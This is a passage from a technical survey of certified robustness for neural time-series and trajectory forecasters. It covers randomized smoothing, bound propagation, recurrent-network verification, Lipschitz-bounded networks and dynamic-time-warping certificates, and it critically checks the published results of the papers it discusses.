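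They also measured how far each smoothed distribution was from that of the individual noisy forecasts. The mean 2-Wasserstein distance, which is related to W₁ but gives large gaps more weight, was 3.80 for clustered smoothing, 4.70 for the plain mean and 5.18 for the trimmed mean. The abstract describes the 27% improvement over the trimmed mean as a smaller distance to the "groundtruth distribution", but that distribution consists of the noisy forecasts, not the paths that drivers took, so issuing the forecasts without smoothing would give a distance of zero.

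A second experiment used a controller that steers a simulated quadrotor drone through one of two gaps between obstacles. In 100 flights each, the drone crashed 36 times with the original controller, 41 times with the trimmed mean and 10 times with clustered smoothing. The trimmed mean tends to steer between the gaps. Clustered smoothing had 76% fewer crashes than the trimmed mean, though the abstract gives a reduction of 90%. The certificate applies to each control decision separately and does not guarantee that a whole flight avoids the obstacles.

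### Certified bounds on a pedestrian's path

In *Certified Human Trajectory Prediction* (2024), Bahari, Saadatnejad and colleagues certify the stability of the predicted path itself. Their forecasters take nine past positions of a pedestrian and predict the next twelve, which cover 4.8 seconds. To apply median smoothing, they make 100 noisy copies of the past positions, filter some of the noise out of each copy, run the forecaster on each, and take the median of every predicted coordinate. They also tried the mean, with outputs limited to the range of predictions on the training data, but the bounds were considerably wider.

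The budget was 0.1 m for the whole window, which covers errors of only 3.3 cm per position if all nine positions are wrong by the same distance. The table gives the mean error at the last predicted position, in metres. The "certified error" is the largest distance between the true position and any point within the bounds.

| Forecaster | Error without smoothing | Error with smoothing | Certified error |
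|---|---|---|---|
| D-Pool | 1.14 | 1.23 | 2.00 |
| AutoBot | 1.14 | 1.17 | 2.05 |
| EqMotion | 1.12 | 1.14 | 2.07 |

Accuracy fell only slightly, but the bounds were wide. For EqMotion, at an error of 1.13 m, the bounds extended 0.99 m from the predicted final position, about ten times the perturbation budget. This distance grew to 1.21 m when Bahari and colleagues added noise to the paths of everyone in the scene.

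For comparison, a forecast that simply extends the step between the last two positions can move by 1.77 m at the same budget, because it multiplies any error in that step by twelve. A forecast that extends the average speed over the whole window can move by only 0.29 m, but it responds slowly when someone changes direction.

The filter tightens the bounds considerably, from 1.20 m to 0.78 m at an error of 1.2 m. The later conference version (Bahari, Saadatnejad et al., 2025) replaces the filter with a denoiser based on a diffusion model, a network trained to turn noise into realistic data.

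The published bounds are estimates, because the pseudo-code takes the percentiles directly from the 100 noisy forecasts. With σ = 0.08 m, the upper bound is the 89th percentile. To be 99.9% confident that a single upper bound is high enough, Bahari and colleagues would have to use the second-largest of the 100 forecasts. To be that confident about all 24 coordinates at once, they would have to use the largest and smallest forecasts as the upper and lower bounds.

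### Certifying the best of several paths

Many forecasters of human movement output several paths, and researchers often score only the one closest to what the person did. Bahari and colleagues apply the same rule to certificates by keeping the best of 20 predicted paths for each noisy copy of the input, then taking the median of the paths kept. The error fell to 0.39 m and the bounds to 0.51 m.

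A vehicle cannot compute this certificate while driving, because identifying the best of the 20 predicted paths requires knowing where the pedestrian will go. The certificate also does not limit how much the other 19 paths can change. A forecaster that always produced the same 20 widely spread paths would be perfectly stable by this measure, and one of its paths might often be close to the pedestrian's actual path.

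*TrajRS* (Zhang, Jin et al., 2026) certifies either the best predicted path or all of them. A path is safe if its average distance from the true path is at most a threshold, such as 2 m. If a share p of the noisy windows gives safe results, the certified radius is σΦ⁻¹(p). This certificate concerns accuracy under attack. Like the best-of-20 rule, it needs the true path, so it can be used to test a forecaster but not on the road.

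In one scene outside a hotel, with σ = 0.3 m and all paths required to be safe, the forecaster Trajectron++ had a certified radius of 0.73 m at every threshold from 2 to 5 m, which is about the largest radius that the 1,000 noisy windows could certify. Another forecaster, MemoNet, could not be certified at 2 m and had a radius of 0.17 m at 3 m and 0.56 m at 5 m. A forecaster designed to predict paths in different directions can pass only if the threshold is large.

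The guarantee is weaker than "all possible predictions" suggests. The theorem ensures that at least half of the noisy windows remain safe under attack, so up to half could give unsafe paths. The algorithm also counts a window as safe if only 99% of its paths are. The definition allows every person's path to change by r, but the certified radius limits the combined perturbation across the whole scene. If an attacker alters the paths of four people equally, a radius of 0.73 m covers only about 0.37 m for each.

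### Smoothing under attack at junctions and roundabouts

*Evaluating randomized smoothing as a defense against adversarial attacks in trajectory prediction* (Schumann, Figueiredo and colleagues, 2026) measures how well smoothing works against realistic attacks. It uses L-GAP and rounD, which contains real vehicle paths recorded at German roundabouts. The attacker drives the car whose path is being predicted and has full access to the forecaster. The attack changes the car's past acceleration and steering, so the altered path remains drivable. The path's displacement is limited to 0.25, 0.5 or 1 m.

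The defence averages the forecasts from 20 noisy copies of the past path, with noise added either directly to the positions or to the control inputs that produced them. The table shows the average distance in metres between the forecast and true paths. All the smoothed versions use σ = 0.25 m, and only the one marked "trained" was also trained with noise.

| Data and forecaster | Smoothing | No attack | 0.25 m attack | 1 m attack |
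|---|---|---|---|---|
| rounD, Trajectron++ | None | 0.116 | 4.989 | 6.335 |
| | Positions | 0.341 | 1.405 | 2.708 |
| | Controls, trained | 0.376 | 0.487 | 1.104 |
| rounD, ADAPT | None | 0.537 | 0.655 | 0.747 |
| | Positions | 1.504 | 1.582 | 1.644 |
| | Controls | 0.494 | 0.541 | 0.569 |
| L-GAP, Trajectron++ | None | 0.473 | 0.663 | 2.057 |
| | Positions | 0.471 | 0.637 | 2.020 |
| L-GAP, ADAPT | None | 1.169 | 1.867 | 2.952 |
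| | Controls | 1.164 | 1.509 | 1.428 |

The largest gain was for Trajectron++ on rounD, where the best version cut the error under the 0.25 m attack by 90%. Smoothing the positions barely helped Trajectron++ on L-GAP.

The abstract's claim that these gains come "without compromising accuracy in non-adversarial settings" holds for only some rows. For Trajectron++ on rounD, the best defence against the 0.25 m attack more than tripled the clean error, from 0.116 to 0.376 m, an exception that Schumann and colleagues note in the text. For ADAPT on rounD, smoothing the controls reduced the clean error slightly, but smoothing the positions nearly tripled it, from 0.537 to 1.504 m, which is twice the error of the undefended model under the strongest attack. To keep clean accuracy, an operator therefore has to find the right kind of noise for each forecaster, and none of the tested settings kept it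 for Trajectron++ on rounD.

Poorly chosen smoothing can also increase the error under attack. When Schumann and colleagues smoothed the controls of Trajectron++ on rounD with σ = 1 m and no noise in training, the error under the 0.25 m attack rose from 4.989 m to 10.604 m.

All these figures were measured under one type of attack. Schumann and colleagues did not compute any certificates, and they leave to future work whether the guarantees would be tight enough to be useful. With twenty noisy copies, 99.9% confidence and σ = 0.25 m, even a certificate that only requires half of the noisy forecasts to stay within a region would have a radius of at most 0.14 m for the whole window. An attacker who moves a single position by 0.25 m would exceed that radius.

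### Noise on positions or on controls

Independent noise on each position produces paths that no car could drive. In the L-GAP setup, the past positions are 0.1 seconds apart. Noise of 0.25 m on each implies random accelerations of about 61 m/s², more than six times the acceleration of gravity. Real traffic data contains no such paths, so a forecaster trained on it may make erratic predictions.

Adding noise to the controls avoids this. The defender works out the accelerations and steering that explain the recorded path, adds noise to them, and computes a new path from the same starting position and speed. Schumann and colleagues choose the noise so that the errors add up to about σ by the end of the window. For σ = 0.25 m and ten time steps, this requires acceleration noise of 1.4 m/s², which is within the range of ordinary driving.

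A certificate based on this noise covers changes to the controls, so its radius is no longer a distance in metres. Acceleration and steering have different units, so the defender has to divide each change by the noise level of that control before adding them up. Figueiredo and colleagues computed certificates of this kind on L-GAP, because their forecaster takes 18 control values as input.

Such a radius suits an attacker who has to drive the altered path. A total change of 0.5 m/s² in the ℓ2 norm, spread over nine accelerations, can move the last position by about 8 cm. But if a faulty sensor misplaces a single position in the middle of the window by 10 cm, the implied accelerations change by 10, −20 and 10 m/s², an ℓ2 change of about 24 m/s². This is far outside any radius that could be certified with noise of 1.4 m/s², whereas in a certificate for positions the same error would be a change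 of 0.1 m.

An error that shifts the whole path by 10 cm, such as one caused by a badly calibrated camera, changes the starting position but not the controls. The certificate does not cover this error because the starting position receives no noise.

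## Bounding a forecast by tracing input ranges through the network

An operator who has the forecaster's weights can bound its possible forecasts without using random noise. The method, called bound propagation, starts with every input window that the perturbation budget allows. It then goes through the network layer by layer, computing at each layer a set that contains every value the units could take. The certificate holds if every forecast in the final set is within the tolerance ε of the issued forecast.

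To keep the calculation manageable, the sets have simple shapes and usually include some values that the network cannot produce, so the bound can be loose.

### Intervals

The simplest method, interval propagation, records only the lowest and highest value of each unit. The highest value of a weighted sum uses the top of the range for each input with a positive weight and the bottom for each input with a negative weight. A ReLU unit replaces negative ends of a range with zero. The calculation takes about as much computation as two runs of the network.

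Suppose two units, a and b, both copy an input x of 1 ± 0.1, and the output is a − 0.9b. Each unit ranges from 0.9 to 1.1, so interval arithmetic bounds the output between 0.9 − 0.99 = −0.09 and 1.1 − 0.81 = 0.29. But a and b both equal x, so the output is 0.1x, which lies between 0.09 and 0.11. The computed interval is 19 times as wide as the true range because its ends combine different values of x, such as 1.1 in a and 0.9 in b for the upper end. In a forecaster, the units in the first layer usually share many of the same readings, so the same error can occur throughout the network.

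### Linear relaxation

Keeping x as a symbol fixes this. Because a and b both equal x, the calculation can simplify a − 0.9b to 0.1x before inserting any numbers, which makes the range exact.

Linear relaxation, as *Closing the Loop* (2026) describes it, finds two linear functions of the input that bound the whole network's output, one from below and one from above. Weighted sums cause no error, so all the looseness in the bounds comes from the nonlinear units.

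Let z be the weighted sum that enters a ReLU unit. If the range of z does not cross zero, the unit is linear over that range and needs no approximation. If the range crosses zero, two straight lines must enclose the ReLU curve. *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026) gives the standard choice. The upper line joins the end points of the curve, and the lower line is αz, for any slope α between 0 and 1. If z ranges from −1 to 3, the upper line passes through (−1, 0) and (3, 3), so it is 0.75z + 0.75.

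A ReLU unit can make the linear load forecaster with weights 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 subtract half of any amount by which the latest reading exceeds 51 MW. With readings of 52, 50 and 47 MW, latest first, the forecast is 50.9 − 0.5 = 50.4 MW. If each reading may be off by up to 2 MW, the unit's input, which is the latest reading minus 51, ranges from −1 to 3.

| Method | Lowest forecast | Highest forecast |
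|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 47.4 MW | 52.9 MW |
| Linear relaxation with α = 1 | 48.9 MW | 51.4 MW |
| True range | 48.9 MW | 51.4 MW |

For a tolerance of 2 MW, linear relaxation proves stability but the interval calculation does not, because it allows the latest reading to be high in the weighted sum and low in the ReLU unit at the same time.

The upper bound depends on the slope α. With α = 0, it would be 52.9 MW, no better than the interval's. Verification programs therefore adjust the slopes by gradient descent to tighten the final bound, which remains valid because every slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid line.

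The same lines work for any norm. Once the bounds are linear in the window, the worst case is the value at the received window plus or minus r times the dual norm of the weights, as for a linear forecaster. With an ℓ2 budget of 2 MW in the example, the lower bound is 49.37 MW and the true minimum is 49.54 MW. The bound is loose because the lines must hold for all readings within 2 MW, including combinations that exceed the ℓ2 budget. *SDP-CROWN* (2025) shows that this can make a relaxation too loose by a factor of up to √n for a layer that receives n values, which is almost 10 for 96 values.

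### Star sets

A star set describes the possible values as a centre plus a combination of fixed directions, with linear constraints on the coefficients. In the first example, the input is x = 1 + 0.1s, where s lies between −1 and 1. The units a and b both equal 1 + 0.1s, with the same s, so a − 0.9b = 0.1 + 0.01s, and the range is again exact.

A weighted sum changes a star's centre and directions but leaves its constraints unchanged. At a ReLU unit whose range crosses zero, the exact method splits the star into one part with z ≥ 0 and one with z ≤ 0. With k such units there can be up to 2ᵏ stars, about a million for k = 20. The approximate method keeps a single star and adds a coefficient for the unit's output, which must lie between the curve's two straight pieces and the upper line. Solving a linear optimisation problem then gives the range of the forecast. This takes longer than linear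 relaxation but can give tighter bounds, because the star uses both lower lines, 0 and z, instead of only one.

### Why recurrent networks are harder

A recurrent network processes the window one step at a time. At each step, it uses the same weights to update its hidden state, a list of numbers that summarises the readings so far. A verifier usually treats each time step as a separate layer, so for a window of 96 hours the network becomes at least 96 layers deep.

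Intervals can become far too wide over many steps. Suppose the state is a point with two coordinates and each step rotates it by 45 degrees, which would let a network track an eight-step cycle. If both coordinates start with an uncertainty of ±0.1, the true uncertainty is still ±0.1 after 24 steps, or three full turns. But interval propagation encloses the tilted square of possible states in a larger upright box at every step, so the intervals grow by a factor of √2 each time and reach about ±410.

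Linear relaxation tracks the rotation exactly, but it adds an error at each ReLU unit whose input range crosses zero, and that error carries into the next step. For a range of −1 to 3, the parallel lines that bound the ReLU from above and below are 0.75 apart. If each step adds an error of 0.75, the total after 24 steps is 6.9 when each step passes on 90% of the error it received, and 66 when each step amplifies that error by 10%. In practice the error can grow faster, because wider ranges also widen the gap between the lines at later steps.

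Long short-term memory networks (LSTMs), a common type of recurrent network, present a second problem. An LSTM stores information in a cell state c, which it updates with gates, numbers between 0 and 1 that depend on the latest reading and the hidden state:

new c = f · c + i · g.

The forget gate f determines how much of the old state to keep, and the input gate i determines how much of the new value g to add. Under attack, both factors of each product are uncertain. If f = 0.5 + 0.1s and c = 10 + 0.5t, where s and t lie between −1 and 1, then

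f · c = 5 + s + 0.25t + 0.05st.

The last term is a nonlinear product, so the verifier has to enclose its curved surface between two planes. *Tighter Truncated Rectangular Prism Approximation for RNN Robustness Verification* (2025) identifies such products as the main challenge in verifying recurrent networks.

### PROVER: fitting planes to the gates

An early verifier, POPQORN, ran a slow optimisation to find the planes for every gate product. Ryou, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Scalable Polyhedral Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks*, replaced this with a faster method called PROVER. To find a lower plane, it takes four steps:

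1. Pick 100 random points in the region of possible inputs and find the closest plane that stays below the surface at all of them.
2. Check the rest of the region. The plane can only cut furthest into the surface at the corners or at a few points that calculus identifies, so PROVER computes the largest violation exactly and lowers the plane by that amount.
3. Repeat the fit with points from four triangular parts of the region, which gives five valid planes.
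4. Take a weighted average of the five planes and adjust the weights by gradient descent until the final bound proves the desired result.

A weighted average of valid lower bounds is also a valid lower bound, so adjusting the weights cannot produce a false certificate. In an example with two output classes, Ryou and colleagues needed to prove that the correct class always has the higher score. Using weighted planes instead of one plane per product raised the lower bound on the score difference from −0.11, which was inconclusive, to 0.01, which is positive and therefore proves the claim.

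The number of time steps had the greatest effect on the results. Ryou and colleagues cut images of handwritten digits into strips and fed them to an LSTM with 32 hidden units, allowing each pixel to change by 0.01. PROVER certified 91% of the images with four strips and 63% with seven. Increasing the number of layers from one to three, with four strips, did not reduce the share certified. In a separate test with seven strips, the largest certified perturbation was smaller for early strips than for later ones, because errors that enter early pass through more steps.

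PROVER was also the first verifier to certify realistic speech classifiers based on LSTMs. With one plane per product, it certified 86% of recordings of spoken digits at a perturbation of −90 decibels and 70% at −80 decibels, which is one ten-thousandth of the recording's peak. These certificates cover the preprocessing that turns sound into frequencies. When Ryou and colleagues used intervals for the nonlinear parts of that preprocessing, the shares fell to 61% and 20%. A forecaster's scaling and feature calculations can loosen a certificate in the same way.

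The largest network in the study had four LSTM layers of 256 units each and recognised six human activities from motion sensor data. Bounding with weighted planes certified more inputs than bounding with single planes at every perturbation limit tested.

### Splitting the units that cause the most error

*Robustness Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Abstraction Refinement* (Lin and Hong, 2026) starts with linear relaxation. If that fails to certify the input, the method picks a ReLU unit whose input range crosses zero and splits the range at zero. A range of −1 to 3 becomes −1 to 0, where the output is zero, and 0 to 3, where the output equals the input. The relaxation of that unit is then exact in both cases, and the input is certified if both pass. In the load forecast with the ℓ2 budget, one such split raises the lower bound from 49.37 to 49.54 MW, which is the true minimum.

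Each further split can double the number of cases, so it matters which units are split. Lin and Hong estimate how much each hidden unit contributes to the output, keep the five most influential units whose ranges cross zero, and split the earliest ones first. An early split also tightens the bounds at all later steps.

Smooth activation functions such as tanh never become exactly linear. For LSTMs, Lin and Hong choose the split point, which may not be at zero, to minimize the area between the bounding lines.

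The experiment used 50 inputs per network. For each input, the perturbation budget was raised in steps of 0.001 until linear relaxation failed, and splitting was then tried at that budget. The table shows how many of these inputs splitting recovered in ReLU networks.

| Data | Time steps | 16 hidden units | 32 | 64 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 photographs | 8 | 24 of 43 | 33 of 47 | 32 of 50 | 25 of 50 |
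| CIFAR10 photographs | 32 | 18 of 50 | 17 of 50 | 12 of 50 | 4 of 50 |
| Pen strokes of digits | 30 | 20 of 50 | 24 of 50 | 10 of 50 | 4 of 50 |
| Pen strokes of digits | 45 | 5 of 50 | 11 of 50 | 3 of 50 | 6 of 50 |

Splitting usually recovered a smaller share of inputs as sequences got longer, since a fixed number of splits removes a smaller fraction of the accumulated error. In the LSTM test, networks with eight units recovered 38 of 49 inputs at two time steps and 15 of 50 at seven. The largest networks in that test had 32 units, and the longest sequences had seven time steps. The test only shows that a recovered input passes at the first budget where linear relaxation failed, so the gain may be very small.

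All these networks classify images or pen strokes rather than forecast time series. Their longest sequence has 45 steps, whereas a week of hourly readings has 168. The threat model would still suit a meter, because the perturbation budget applies to each time step separately. With one reading per step, the budget limits how much each reading can change.

### Battery charge and engine life

Formal verification of networks that predict a number from sensor data is rarer. *Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks using Star-Based Reachability Analysis* (Pal, Manzanas Lopez and Johnson, 2023) applies approximate star sets to two such networks. One estimates the charge of a lithium-ion battery from five features, including voltage, current and temperature. The other estimates how long a jet engine can run before it needs repair, from 17 features. Both are convolutional networks, which apply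 the same small filters along the series, so they can accept windows of different lengths.

The experiments added bounded noise to either one feature or all of them, at either the last time step or all 30, and measured robustness in two ways over 100 consecutive windows. The stricter measure counts the windows in which every possible output lies within an allowed band around the true value. The other is the average share of the output range that lies inside the band.

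For the battery, the band was ±5% around the true charge. With noise in only one feature, every window passed at all noise levels up to 10% of the mean. The table shows the results for noise in all five features.

| Noise | Windows fully inside the band | Average share inside | Time, noise at last step | Time, noise at all steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100% | 100% | 0.8 s | 36 s |
| 2.5% | 0% | 74% | 0.8 s | 59 s |
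| 5% | 0% | 36% | 0.9 s | 92 s |

The strict measure falls from 100% to zero between 1% and 2.5% noise, although the ranges widen gradually. If the output range contained the whole band, a share of 74% means it was about 1.35 times as wide as the band, and at 5% noise it was about 2.8 times as wide. Both measures were the same whether the noise affected only the last step or all 30, so the network seems to rely almost entirely on the latest readings. Pal and colleagues also suggest that noise at the last step has the most influence.

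The extra time steps made the calculation much slower. With noise in one feature, the average time rose about thirtyfold, from 0.7 to 21 seconds, although the study's text describes it as "almost three times longer".

For the engine, the allowed band was ±10 around the true remaining life, and at most 13% of the windows passed. With noise at the last step, an average of 13% of the computed range was also inside the band, so the other 87% of windows had no overlap with it. The computed range always contains the output for the clean input, so the forecasts for those windows were outside the band even without noise. The low score therefore reflects an inaccurate network, and Pal and colleagues acknowledge that it does not follow the true values well. A certificate that measured movement from the network's own forecast could have given a much better result.

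With noise in one engine feature at all time steps, the share of verified windows fell from 13% to 8% as the noise increased, and the average time rose from 33 to 108 seconds. Pal and colleagues left out the case with noise in all 17 features at all time steps because the calculation took too long. The noise levels are uncertain because the text gives 0.1%, 0.5% and 1% of the mean, while the results table gives 1%, 2.5% and 5%.

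### An audio study with inconsistent results

*Formal Verification of Long Short-Term Memory based Audio Classifiers* (Pal and Johnson, 2023) extended star sets to LSTMs. One of its networks distinguishes white, brown and pink noise. When all time steps were perturbed by 50% of the mean, 80% of the sequences passed verification, but only 8% passed at 90%.

The results for an LSTM trained on recordings of Japanese vowels contradict each other. With 50% noise at all time steps, 68% of the sequences were certified when one feature varied and 75% when all twelve varied. Every change to one feature is also a permitted change to all twelve, so an exact method could not certify more sequences when all twelve vary.

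The printed rule for multiplying two stars may be part of the problem. It multiplies the centres but does not scale each star's directions by the other star's centre, and it leaves out the product of the two uncertainties. In the forget-gate example, adding the unscaled directions gives a range of 4.4 to 5.6, which is narrower than the true range of 3.8 to 6.3. If the software follows the printed rule, its results are therefore not proofs.

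### Verification tools in 2025 and 2026

Several current tools accept the kinds of network that forecasters use. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) describes a contest between seven tools on 25 benchmarks. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear relaxation with splitting. Its developers and those of PyRAT, which came third, state that their tools support recurrent networks and transformers. At least four tools attempted collins-rul-cnn, a benchmark named after remaining useful life, the quantity in the engine study.

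Support for transformers is not enough to make a large pretrained forecaster verifiable in practice. The products in its attention layers raise the same difficulty as those in LSTM gates, and they involve many pairs of time steps. A single search of arXiv for work from 2025 onwards found no formally verified neural forecaster of any kind, though it may have missed some.

*NNV3* (Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest version of the tool that Pal and colleagues used, now extended to time series of varying length and networks that represent power grids. *Reachability-Based Formal Verification of Graph Neural Networks with Node and Edge Features* (2026) tested one such network, which calculates the state of a standard 24-node test grid. The method verified 54.5% of the nodes at a perturbation of 0.02, 2.2% at 0.05 and none at 0.1. Verification time rose from 5.1 seconds at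 0.01 to 72.7 seconds at 0.1, because more ReLU ranges crossed zero. The network does not forecast, but a load forecaster of similar size could show the same sharp drop in the share of outputs verified.

When exact analysis takes too long, NNV3 offers a probabilistic mode that runs the network on sampled inputs and uses conformal prediction to bound most of the outputs. This guarantee suits random noise better than deliberate attacks, because an attacker can search for the small share of inputs whose outputs fall outside the bound. Some prediction intervals designed to withstand attacks also use deterministic bounds.

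Sampling can weaken a guarantee even if the network analysis is exact. *Formal Verification of Local Robustness of a Classification Algorithm* (2025) studied a system for a space application that converts a time series into a histogram and then classifies it. The researchers could not verify the conversion, so they perturbed each series several times and drew an envelope around the resulting histograms. They then proved that the network gives the same label throughout the envelope, but the proof does not cover permitted perturbations whose histograms fall outside it.

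### Networks with a small Lipschitz constant

Another approach is to build a network whose Lipschitz constant is at most a known value, L. If the input changes by at most r, the forecast changes by at most L × r. This bound holds for every input window, so the operator can compute it once, before the data arrive.

Finding the smallest valid L for an existing ReLU network is NP-hard, but an upper bound is easy to compute. Each layer stretches a change in its input by at most a certain factor, ReLU units do not stretch it, and the product of the factors bounds L for the whole network. This product is often far too large. In the a − 0.9b example, the factors are √2 for copying x twice and √1.81 for the output, which gives L ≤ 1.90, while the true constant is 0.1. The bound is loose because, like interval bounds, it does not account for a and b being copies of the same input.

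Researchers can constrain the layers during training, for example so that each has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. The whole network then has a Lipschitz constant L ≤ 1, so a forecast tolerance of 2 MW gives a certified ℓ2 radius of at least 2 MW at every window.

Capping the network's Lipschitz constant L prevents it from representing some useful forecasts. A forecaster that continues the latest trend, with weights of 1.5 and −0.5, has a constant of 1.58, so a network with L ≤ 1 cannot reproduce it. Extending a pedestrian's last step over twelve future steps requires a constant of 17.7. An operator can allow a larger L, but the certified radius shrinks in proportion. A network with L ≤ 1 can still represent weekly persistence and a plain average, which both have constants of at most 1.

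ReLU units loosen the bound further. The function |x| has a Lipschitz constant of 1, but a ReLU network computes it as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The two linear layers each have a constant of √2, so their product is 2. Units that sort pairs of values avoid this. They can compute |x| by sorting x/√2 and −x/√2, subtracting the smaller from the larger, and dividing by √2. Every factor is then 1.

In a recurrent network, the factor by which the state update can magnify a difference compounds at every time step, so a factor of 1.1 grows to almost 10 over 24 steps. A factor of 0.9 keeps the bound small, but at most 8% of any difference in the state remains after 24 steps. The load at the same hour yesterday would then probably have little influence on the forecast unless it was supplied again as a separate input.

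Standard attention has no finite Lipschitz constant unless its inputs are bounded. For example, a simple attention layer might replace each reading with a weighted average of all the readings, where each weight grows exponentially with the product of the reading being replaced and the reading being weighted. If the readings are 0, 10 and −10, a tiny change to the first reading changes the first output by about 67 times as much. With readings of 0, 100 and −100, the factor is about 6,667. A global bound for a transformer therefore requires limiting its inputs or changing its attention layers.

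### Comparison with noise-based certificates

| | Bound propagation | Lipschitz-bounded network | Randomized smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty | Certain, apart from rounding errors | Certain, apart from rounding errors | Holds with a chosen probability |
| What the operator needs | The weights, and valid bounds for every type of unit | Control over the design and training | The ability to run the model |
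| Model size | Mostly small networks so far | Any size that can be trained with the limit | Any size, if thousands of runs are affordable |
| Norm | Any, but often loose for ℓ2 | The norm that the layers limit, often ℓ2 | ℓ2 with Gaussian noise |
| Certified forecast | The network's own | The network's own | The median or mean over noisy windows |

A method's usefulness can depend on the norm. For weekly persistence with a cap on the change to each reading, interval propagation gives the exact worst case. Smoothing and ℓ2 Lipschitz bounds require converting the cap to an ℓ2 budget, which makes the resulting bound about 13 times too large.

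Deterministic methods may certify a bound that does not hold if the computer rounds it in the wrong direction. PyRAT accounts for this, according to its developers.

If an operator verifies a network and then compresses it to run on a small device, its weights change slightly and the original certificate no longer applies. NNV3 can bound the effect of such changes. In one test, it allowed for the rounding error of 8-bit weights in a single layer of a digit classifier and verified 69 of 100 images, compared with 13 for an earlier method. NNV3 does not yet model the rounding in the device's arithmetic.

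## Certificates for time shifts, altered statistics and continuous streams

Suppose a meter's clock slips by one step, so that the readings (0, 0, 1, 0, 0) arrive as (0, 1, 0, 0, 0). The two series differ by 1 at two positions, so the ℓ2 distance between them is √2. Deleting the peak gives (0, 0, 0, 0, 0), which is at distance 1 from the original. Measured this way, deleting the peak is a smaller change than moving it by one step.

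All the certificates described so far compare readings one time step at a time. Researchers have also built certificates for time shifts, changes that preserve a series' statistics, and attacks on a continuous stream. These results concern anomaly detectors and classifiers, so an operator has to check which parts of each proof still hold for a forecaster.

### Dynamic time warping

The dynamic time warping (DTW) distance pairs up the readings of two series before comparing them. The pairing must start with both first readings, end with both last readings and never go back in time, but it may use a reading more than once. DTW is the smallest ℓ2 distance over all such pairings. In the example, it pairs the peak with the peak and every zero with a zero, so the distance is 0. Users often add a limit w, called the band, which allows only pairs of readings at most w steps apart.

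DTW can always pair each reading with the one at the same time step, so the DTW distance between two series is never larger than their ℓ2 distance. The set of all series within DTW distance e of the original (the DTW ball of radius e) therefore contains the whole ℓ2 ball of radius e. It also contains shifted and stretched series that are much further away in ℓ2, so an attacker limited to DTW distance e has more options than one limited to ℓ2 distance e.

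### How a noise-based bound can cover a DTW ball

In *Fortifying Time Series* (NeurIPS 2025), Liu, Alpcan and colleagues (2026) derive what they describe as the first certificate for DTW distance. Their work concerns anomaly detection, where a detector scores each window and raises an alarm if the score is above a threshold. An attacker may want to hide a real anomaly or cause a false alarm.

The certificate first applies median smoothing to the anomaly score. If the input changes by at most r in ℓ2 norm, the median score stays between two known percentiles of the noisy scores. If both percentiles are on the same side of the threshold, the decision cannot change. With σ = 0.5 and 95% of the noisy scores on the same side of the threshold as the median, the ℓ2 radius is 0.5 × Φ⁻¹(0.95), or about 0.82.

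The next step is to find a DTW radius e small enough that the whole DTW ball fits inside this ℓ2 ball. Computing the DTW distance to every possible series is infeasible, so Liu, Alpcan and colleagues use the Keogh bound, a simple lower bound on that distance. At each time step, the highest and lowest readings of the received window within w steps form an envelope around the window. Any pairing matches each reading of another series with a window reading at most w steps away, so a reading outside the envelope adds at least its distance from the envelope to the DTW distance.

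The envelope allows some movement for free. Let Δᵢ be the larger of the distances from reading i to the top and the bottom of the envelope, and let

R = √(Δ₁² + … + Δₙ²).

A series that stays inside the envelope has a Keogh bound of zero and can be up to R away in ℓ2. The method therefore certifies nothing unless r > R. If r is larger, any series outside the ℓ2 ball must leave the envelope by at least r − R in total, by the triangle inequality. Every series with a DTW distance below

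e = r − R

is then inside the ℓ2 ball, where the decision is certified.

In the five-reading example with w = 1, the envelope runs from 0 to 1 at the three middle steps, so R = √3, or about 1.73. This ℓ2 radius is larger than necessary, because no series at a DTW distance of zero is more than √2 from the original. The Keogh bound is zero for every series inside the envelope, including (0, 1, 0, 1, 0), whose DTW distance from the original is 1.

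The ℓ2 certificate covers every series that the DTW certificate for the same smoothed detector covers. The DTW certificate expresses part of the ℓ2 guarantee in terms of DTW, which is useful if the operator knows the attacker's DTW budget.

### An error in the published radius

Liu, Alpcan and colleagues give a different formula for the DTW radius:

e = √(M² + r² − R²) − M,

where M is the largest Δᵢ. Their proof assumes that the attacker leaves the ℓ2 ball most cheaply by using up all the free movement and then exceeding the envelope at a single step. Exceeding it slightly at every step is cheaper. The formula equals r − R only when all the free movement is at one step, and otherwise it is too large.

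For example, suppose 25 readings rise steadily from 40 to 64 MW. With w = 1, every Δᵢ is 1 MW, so R = 5 MW. If r = 6 MW, the published formula gives a DTW radius of 2.46 MW, while r − R is 1 MW. Adding 1.25 MW to every reading gives a new series that is 6.25 MW away in ℓ2, outside the certified ball. But pairing each new reading with the next original reading leaves differences of only 0.25 MW except at the two ends, so the DTW distance is at most 2.15 MW. The new series is therefore within the published DTW radius, even though the ℓ2 certificate on which that radius relies does not cover it.

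This counterexample is a new calculation. It does not change the condition r > R, so the mistake does not affect the published share of certified windows. However, the published radii are larger than the proof supports.

### Which windows can be certified

The free movement R is small only if the readings change little within the band. For an hourly load that follows a smooth daily cycle with a standard deviation of 1, R over a window of 50 readings is about 2.0 with a one-hour band and 8.8 with a four-hour band. At 99.9% confidence, 1,000 noisy copies can certify an ℓ2 radius of at most about 2.5σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. To cover R, σ would have to be at least 0.8 for the one-hour band and 3.6 for the four-hour band, and the latter is 3.6 times the load's own standard deviation.

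Liu, Alpcan and colleagues used windows of 50 readings, a band of four steps, σ = 0.5 and 1,000 noisy copies. These settings limit the ℓ2 radius to about 1.23. A window can meet the condition only if its readings typically differ from the others within four steps by less than 0.17, so the certified windows must have been nearly flat.

In their tests of the detector COUTA on the Server Machine Dataset (SMD), which records the load on computers in a cluster, the share of certified windows fell as the window length and band increased. It was 94% for 10 readings and a band of two steps, 78% for 50 readings and a band of four, and 33% for 200 readings and a band of ten.

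The main experiments covered eight datasets and three detectors. The table gives a selection, with detection quality measured by the F1 score.

| Data | Detector | F1, original | F1, smoothed | Windows certified | Mean published DTW radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMAP (spacecraft telemetry) | COUTA | 0.794 | 0.961 | 51% | 0.037 |
| MSL (Mars rover) | COUTA | 0.911 | 0.706 | 56% | 0.057 |
| SMD (servers) | DeepSVDDTS | 0.725 | 0.733 | 94% | 0.255 |
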